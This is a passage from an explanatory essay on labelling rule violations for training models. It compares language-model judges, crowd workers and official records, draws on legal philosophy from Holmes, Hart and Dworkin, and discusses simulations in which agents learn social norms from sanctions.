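Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates when judged separately than when judged within the full set. In nearly all of these cases, the models found fewer violations when they saw the full set. The share of exchanges where the overall verdict contradicted the separate ones rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some increase would occur even if the other rules had no influence, because a model that wrongly finds a violation of each rule 1% of the time would find at least one in 44% of harmless exchanges over 57 separate calls. But this can't explain why individual rules had lower violation rates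 within the full set.

As with people, splitting the question led to more findings of violation. However, the models were asked about violations both times, so the comparison does not test factual questions against normative ones. Liao and colleagues also had no human verdicts to show which answers were right. Some of the largest shifts concerned rules such as "Be warm", where leniency may be sensible, but models also became more lenient about rules that OpenAI treats as binding. Training one model to make its overall verdicts match its separate ones reduced contradictions from 71% to 38% of new exchanges. The researchers say that training the separate verdicts to match the overall ones would have been equally valid.

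In studies comparing models with people, the results depend on the task and the model. Nunes and colleagues gave their stories about rules to 13 models. In one experiment with four of the newer models, the correlation between a model's average answers and people's was typically about 0.91, and never below 0.77. Some stories were written after the earlier models' training data ended, so those models could not have memorised the answers to those stories.

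Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found much weaker agreement. They took 138 invented insurance disputes that 1,338 people had already judged and asked 15 models about each one in nine wordings, some negated or with the options reversed. Only 9 of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. None of these models reasons before answering, and most are small, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But it is a reason to vary the wording before relying on a model's labels.

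A model that matches people well may still be no better than one labeller. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), on a set of questions about legal meaning, GPT-4.1 differed from the average human answer by 19.7 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 22.9, while a typical individual differed by 21 to 23. The average of 20 independent people would differ by about 5 points. Averaging 20 answers from one model would help much less, because its answers vary less than people's. In Nunes and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4o's answers to the same story had about half the spread of human answers.

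Agreement between models is not good evidence of accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer scoring instructions made model judges agree more with each other but not more with people. Models may also apply a written definition more literally than people do. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three of four human annotators did not flag an item involving piracy that the written definition of crime covered, apparently because they didn't think of piracy as a real crime. Their label is an error if a model trained on the labels should predict what the definition's author would decide, but it may be the better label if the model should predict what the annotators' own community would punish.

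### Comparison with official records

| | Purpose-made labels | Official records |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The researcher chooses the items | Complaints, patrols, settlements and other filters choose them |
| Stakes | Nobody is punished | The verdict affects a real person |
| Authority | None, unless officials do the labelling | The institution's own |
| Context | Only what the researcher shows | Often more than the file contains |
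| Cost | About 5 cents per judgment in the 2023 study | Cheap to reuse, expensive to check |

The main advantage of collecting labels this way is that the researcher controls the sample, but hand-picking borderline items gives a dataset some of the same faults as a court's docket. A random sample avoids them, as random tax audits do, but the researcher needs a collection to sample from. Balagopalan and colleagues took their images and comments from existing collections, which contain only what somebody had photographed or written down.

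Crowd workers' verdicts have no real consequences, which could distort the labels in either direction. If people are lenient because a verdict might hurt somebody, they may be even more lenient when it really will. But officials, unlike crowd workers, have to answer for the violations they miss, which could make them stricter. Wynn and colleagues treat norms as patterns of behaviour that a group maintains by sanctioning violations. No residents enforce the invented pet code, so its labels show how workers read a rule, not what any community punishes.

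Crowd workers also spend little time on each item. The four datasets cost about $23,800 before tax for some 480,000 judgments, or roughly 5 cents per judgment. At the researchers' target pay of at least $12 an hour, that allows about 15 seconds for each one. Nunes and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who had to answer within 4 seconds gave more weight to a rule's purpose, and less to its wording, than people who had to wait 15 seconds. Quick labels may therefore differ systematically from the verdicts of officials who have time to think.

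Labels collected by asking people also contain noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of similar requests on a scale from 0 to 100. In 11.6% of the comparisons, an annotator either rated two equivalent requests more than 30 points apart or rated the less harmful of two requests as worse. Collecting several labels per item at least lets researchers measure disagreement.

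The labellers' lack of authority matters most when officials decide differently from other people. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had already given to professional judges and students. The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but not by precedent. For the students and GPT-4o it was the other way round. Labels from students would therefore be a poor guide to these judges' decisions, however carefully the students applied the law. In a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law applies, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), models made no mistakes, while judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong. Such a model might help find errors in a record, but it would not predict the errors judges make.

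In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) object that a crowd has no democratic mandate to settle what a law means. Their objection is strongest when someone uses crowd labels to decide cases. A modeller who only wants to forecast verdicts can use labels from people without authority, but has to check them against the institution's decisions.

If labellers see exactly the facts that the predictor will receive, no hidden fact can influence both an item's label and whether it enters the data. But labellers then have to guess any missing context, such as the thread that a fantasy football comment came from, which the community's own moderators could see.

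Researchers can use a few official labels to correct a larger set of cheap ones. Suppose crowd workers judge 10,000 randomly chosen comments from a forum and call 30% of them violations. The forum's moderators then judge a random 500 of these and find violations in 22%, while the crowd had found violations in 31% of the same 500. Subtracting this 9-point difference from 30% gives an estimate of about 21% for the moderators' rate across all 10,000. The gap ranged from under 8 points to almost 20 across the four invented codes, so the moderators would have to judge enough comments of each kind to estimate a separate correction for each rule.

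## Whether an official record can be wrong about a community's norms

A modeller might treat forum moderators' labels as correct and change crowd workers' labels to match, or might estimate how often the moderators are wrong. Both approaches assume that each case has a correct label. Legal philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether a correct answer exists apart from what officials decide, and which parts of a record count as errors depends on which of their views one accepts.

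### Law as a prediction

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes took the view most favourable to official records in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He recommended looking at the law as a bad man would. A bad man does not care about right and wrong, but he wants to stay out of jail and keep his money, so he needs to know how the courts will act. Holmes therefore defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that anyone who breaks it will have to pay damages.

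If the law is nothing more than a prediction of what courts will do, as Holmes held, courts can't mislabel conduct, because there is no separate fact for their labels to match. That removes label noise but not selection bias, because past verdicts can be a poor sample of the future cases being predicted. In the earlier screening example, only weak claims reached trial, and plaintiffs won 20% of them. A lawyer who relied on those verdicts would tell a client with a strong claim that the chance of winning at trial was 20%, when it was really 80%. That advice would be wrong by Holmes's standard, even though no court had made a mistake.

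On this view, disagreement between judges isn't error either. Holmes complained that people often blame dissent on one side's faulty reasoning. He thought judges weigh competing interests, often without realising it, and then present the result as logic. Neither of the two Miami judges who differed so widely over Colombian asylum claims would be wrong, because there would be no correct outcome.

One difficulty for the prediction theory of law is that a judge who asks whether a contract is valid is not trying to predict her own ruling. The theory also assumes that we know whose decisions to predict. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that nothing would distinguish a court's decision from a private person's without rules that give the court its authority. A dataset builder relies on such a rule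 when counting moderators' removals, but not readers' downvotes, as labels.

### Final but not infallible

Anyone who rejects the prediction theory has to explain how a court can be wrong when nobody can overrule it. Hart compares the court to the scorer in a game. Players can apply the scoring rule themselves, and they mostly agree on the score. Appointing a scorer settles the remaining disputes, because nobody may challenge the scorer's count. But the scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If scorers could award points as they liked, it would be a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

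*Revisiting the Pine Tar Case* (2012) describes a real example from baseball. George Brett hit a home run that put his team ahead in the ninth inning, but the umpires called him out because his bat had too much pine tar on it. His team protested, and the league president overruled the umpires. A dataset of umpires' calls would contain an "out" that the sport's own authorities rejected. If nobody had protested, the call would have been final, but on Hart's view it would have been no more correct.

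*Final But Not Infallible* (1998) describes a guilty verdict as both giving the defendant the legal status of a guilty person and asserting that the defendant broke the law. If the defendant did not break the law, the assertion is false, but the status lasts until someone with the authority removes it. The label "guilty" is then wrong in a dataset for learning what the law forbids, though it is still correct in one for predicting who has a criminal record.

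Hart thinks some cases have no correct verdict in advance. Rules against acts such as killing leave few doubtful cases, because the act nearly always outweighs everything else about the situation. A standard such as reasonable care leaves more, because nobody can foresee every combination of risk and inconvenience it will have to cover. When a new combination comes up, the court has to decide how much sacrifice the extra safety is worth, and its decision helps settle what the standard requires. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Hart still maintained in a postscript to the 1994 edition of *The Concept of Law* that judges have a limited power to create law where existing law is incomplete.

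A court can therefore make a mistake in a clear case, but where the rules leave a case open, there is no earlier answer for it to get wrong. This affects how much label noise a record contains, because records contain many close cases. In the thousand-act example, officials recorded 60 borderline acts and mislabelled 12. If the rules had left all 60 open, none of the 12 would be an error, and a second panel's disagreement would show only that it used its discretion differently. But close cases aren't always open. A speed of 31 mph is close to a limit of 30 but plainly over it, so a court that accepts the speed and still finds that the driver kept to the limit has made a mistake.

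### Right answers in hard cases

In *No Right Answer?* (1978), Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer. His example is a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday makes a contract sacrilegious, and very few of the legislators had thought about it.

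There are two ways to deny that Tom's contract must be either valid or invalid. The law might have a third category between them, as middle age lies between youth and old age. A dataset would then need a third label. Or there might be no third category and the contract is a borderline case, like a man whose age makes it a mistake to say either that he is middle-aged or that he isn't. The dataset builder would then have to leave the label blank.

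Dworkin rejects a third category of agreements that are neither valid nor invalid, because lawyers use "invalid" to mean "not valid", and because the concept exists to tell judges whether they have a duty to enforce an agreement or to refuse. One argument for leaving the label blank is that a statement can't be true if people could still dispute it once they knew all the plain facts. Dworkin responds by imagining a group who discuss what was true of David Copperfield beyond what Dickens wrote. They can't prove that David had an affair with his friend Steerforth, but they can argue about whether an affair would explain his later behaviour better than the alternative. Similarly, Dworkin holds that a legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it more strongly than the opposite claim. If two justifications fit the settled law equally well, the best is the one that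 is morally better.

Some questions have no answer even on this account. For example, nothing in the novel bears on whether David had type A blood. In law, this can happen when two justifications fit the settled law equally well. Dworkin expects such ties to be extremely rare in American and British law, because there is so much settled law, but he accepts that they could arise more easily in a young legal system with few settled rules. A web forum with ten rules and a few years of moderation is closer to a young legal system, so his argument is weaker for moderators than for courts.

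As Steging and Zbiegień explain, legal realists and the later critical legal studies movement deny that legal reasoning yields a single answer. Critical scholars add that existing power relations shape the outcomes. If they are right, there is no neutral law that a court misapplies when it consistently favours landlords, and collecting more of its verdicts would not reveal one.

Measuring how often judges disagree can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect disagreement. The critics think there is no right answer, while Dworkin thinks there is one but it is hard to find. He points out that being unsure whether Richard III murdered the princes doesn't mean there is no true answer. The earlier definition of label noise avoids some of this problem, because a modeller can estimate the noise by having a panel rehear a sample of cases. A panel can't establish Dworkin's right answers, because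 every member could be wrong.

### Norms that depend on punishment

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) models a society without police, where ordinary people punish wrongdoers, for instance by criticising them or refusing to do business with them. Punishing somebody burdens the punisher, and it deters people only if enough others punish the same acts. A shared institution that classifies acts as wrongful or not lets everybody predict what others will punish. Its classifications matter only as long as people act on them.

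An official record can also be wrong about a community's norms when a court rules correctly under its own rules but everybody ignores it. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI agents would notice which institutions a group follows and which it ignores. They put an agent based on a language model into a fruit-harvesting game with a group of pre-programmed agents and one or more institutions that announced how to harvest. An agent with an added module for learning which institution the group followed found the right one faster than an agent without the module, and was better at ignoring an institution that nobody followed. A model trained only on one body's decisions can't make this check, because the decisions don't show whether anybody acted on them.

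Some norms have no official body. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of drivers who, without being told to, honk at someone for not letting other cars merge on a highway. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms by the conventional patterns of approval and disapproval that support them. This includes norms that people can't state precisely, such as how close to stand in conversation. On this definition, the pattern as a whole can't be wrong about the norm, although a single sanction can depart from the pattern.

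Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and philosopher, distinguished being blamed from being blameworthy. An act can be "the natural and proper object of blame" even if nobody blames it. Smith thought we judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial and well-informed spectator would see it. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, want AI agents to have an equivalent of this spectator. It would judge by the community's standards, so it would not condemn whatever those standards allow, but it could recognise a violation that people let pass because they were afraid or didn't know about it.

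### One act, four targets

A predictor could therefore aim at any of four things: the next official's decision, the highest authority's decision, community members' considered view, or the chance of being punished. These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A town's bylaw requires owners to keep their dogs on a lead in the park, but many let them run free early in the morning. Out of 10,000 of these off-lead walks, wardens see 50 and fine the owner in 20 cases. The highest court would uphold every fine, because the bylaw makes no exception for the time of day. When 100 randomly chosen residents hear the arguments on both sides, 70 conclude that owners should be allowed to let their dogs run free at that hour. Other walkers tell the owner off on 300 of the walks, none of which leads to a fine.

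| What the model should predict | Correct label for an early walk off the lead | Errors in the wardens' record of 50 walks |
|---|---|---|
| The next warden's decision | 40% chance of a fine | None |
| The highest authority's decision | Violation | The 30 walks without a fine |
| Members' considered view | No violation | The 20 fines |
| The chance of punishment | 3.2% | None, but the record leaves out 9,950 walks and the 300 times a walker objected |

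Cleaning the record without first deciding what it should predict could make it worse. Relabeling the 30 walks as violations improves the data for predicting the court's decisions but makes them worse for predicting residents' views. The wardens may not have made a mistake in those 30 cases. A warden might agree that the bylaw forbids the walk but think a fine would be petty. In that case, the dataset builder would have made the error by coding "no fine" as "no violation".

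The example also shows an ambiguity in Holmes's theory that a duty is a prediction that somebody will suffer by a court's judgment. If the prediction includes the chance of getting caught, an owner with a 0.2% chance of a fine has hardly any duty to use a lead. Holmes more plausibly meant a prediction of what a court would do if the case came before it, but his bad man would also want to know his chances of getting caught.

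Minority Lyft drivers in Florida were more likely than white drivers to get a citation for driving at the same speed. That gap is an error in the data if a model should predict how the law classifies a given speed. But if the model should predict a driver's chance of a citation, the gap is part of the correct answer, and removing it would make the forecasts less accurate.

An agent could go wrong if it relied on only one of these predictions to decide how to act. If it considered only the chance of punishment, it would treat nearly any rarely caught violation as allowed. If it considered only how the highest court would rule, it would refuse to let the dog off the lead even though most residents accept this.

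### When every sanction is public

A simulation with an ideal record of sanctions shows what such a record would require. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained agents in two games. In one, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more common it is, so the group does best by planting only one. But half the agents prefer eating red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent's colour shows which berries it has recently planted, or turns grey if it has only been eating. Agents can zap one another with a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards costs the target 10 points.

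Whenever one agent is within range of another, the whole group learns what the first agent saw and whether it zapped the other. Zapping counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval. Each agent trains a classifier on this information to predict whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. The agent gets a bonus for zapping when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't. Groups of these agents were more likely to settle on one colour than groups without the classifier, and they earned more reward even after subtracting the reward they lost by being punished.

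Vinitsky and colleagues' shared record includes encounters in which nobody objected, which arrest files leave out, so officials' attention can't distort it. It also has no label noise, because they define a transgression as whatever the group has punished in similar situations. Some groups settled on blue berries, although none of the agents preferred that outcome to red or green. The record still correctly showed what those groups punished, though asking the agents what they wanted would have given a different answer.

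Treating silence as approval can make behaviour that is rarely punished look acceptable. The training method partly avoids this problem by giving punished and unpunished encounters the same total weight, so a score above 0.5 means only that punishment is more common in that situation than on average. On the early dog walks, other walkers said nothing 97% of the time. Suppose that they also told off owners on 90 of 90,000 walks with the dog on a lead. The average rate would be 0.39%, and a classifier trained this way would give the walks without a lead a score of about 0.89, so it would detect the disapproval even though people rarely voice it. It would also detect disapproval of any group of owners whom other walkers disliked, whether or not those owners broke a rule.

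The simulation also assumes that everyone knows which acts are sanctions. On a real road, a honk can be a reprimand or a warning. Even in the game, agents sometimes zap a rival to get a berry, and the record counts this as disapproval too.

Sarkar and colleagues object that real sanctions may be rare and hidden from most people. Vinitsky and colleagues had tested part of this in their other game, where agents must agree on which kind of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from the encounters they witnessed did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents that received the full record. Because the agents with partial records still saw encounters that ended without a zap, the test shows the effect of having less data, which is a milder problem than having only the cases officials chose to record.

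Even a complete record can lack evidence of a norm that works well. Once punishment has stopped everybody from doing something, no new examples appear, and a classifier that keeps learning may stop predicting that the group disapproves of it. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore stopped training their classifiers after a fixed number of steps. When they let the training continue, the group's reward rose early on and then fell, though they could not establish why. If an act never appears among the sanctions, the group may allow it, or the norm against it may be so strong that nobody does it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests looking for acts that people reliably avoid even though they would benefit from them. That requires evidence of what people would gain from an act, which records of past sanctions seldom contain.
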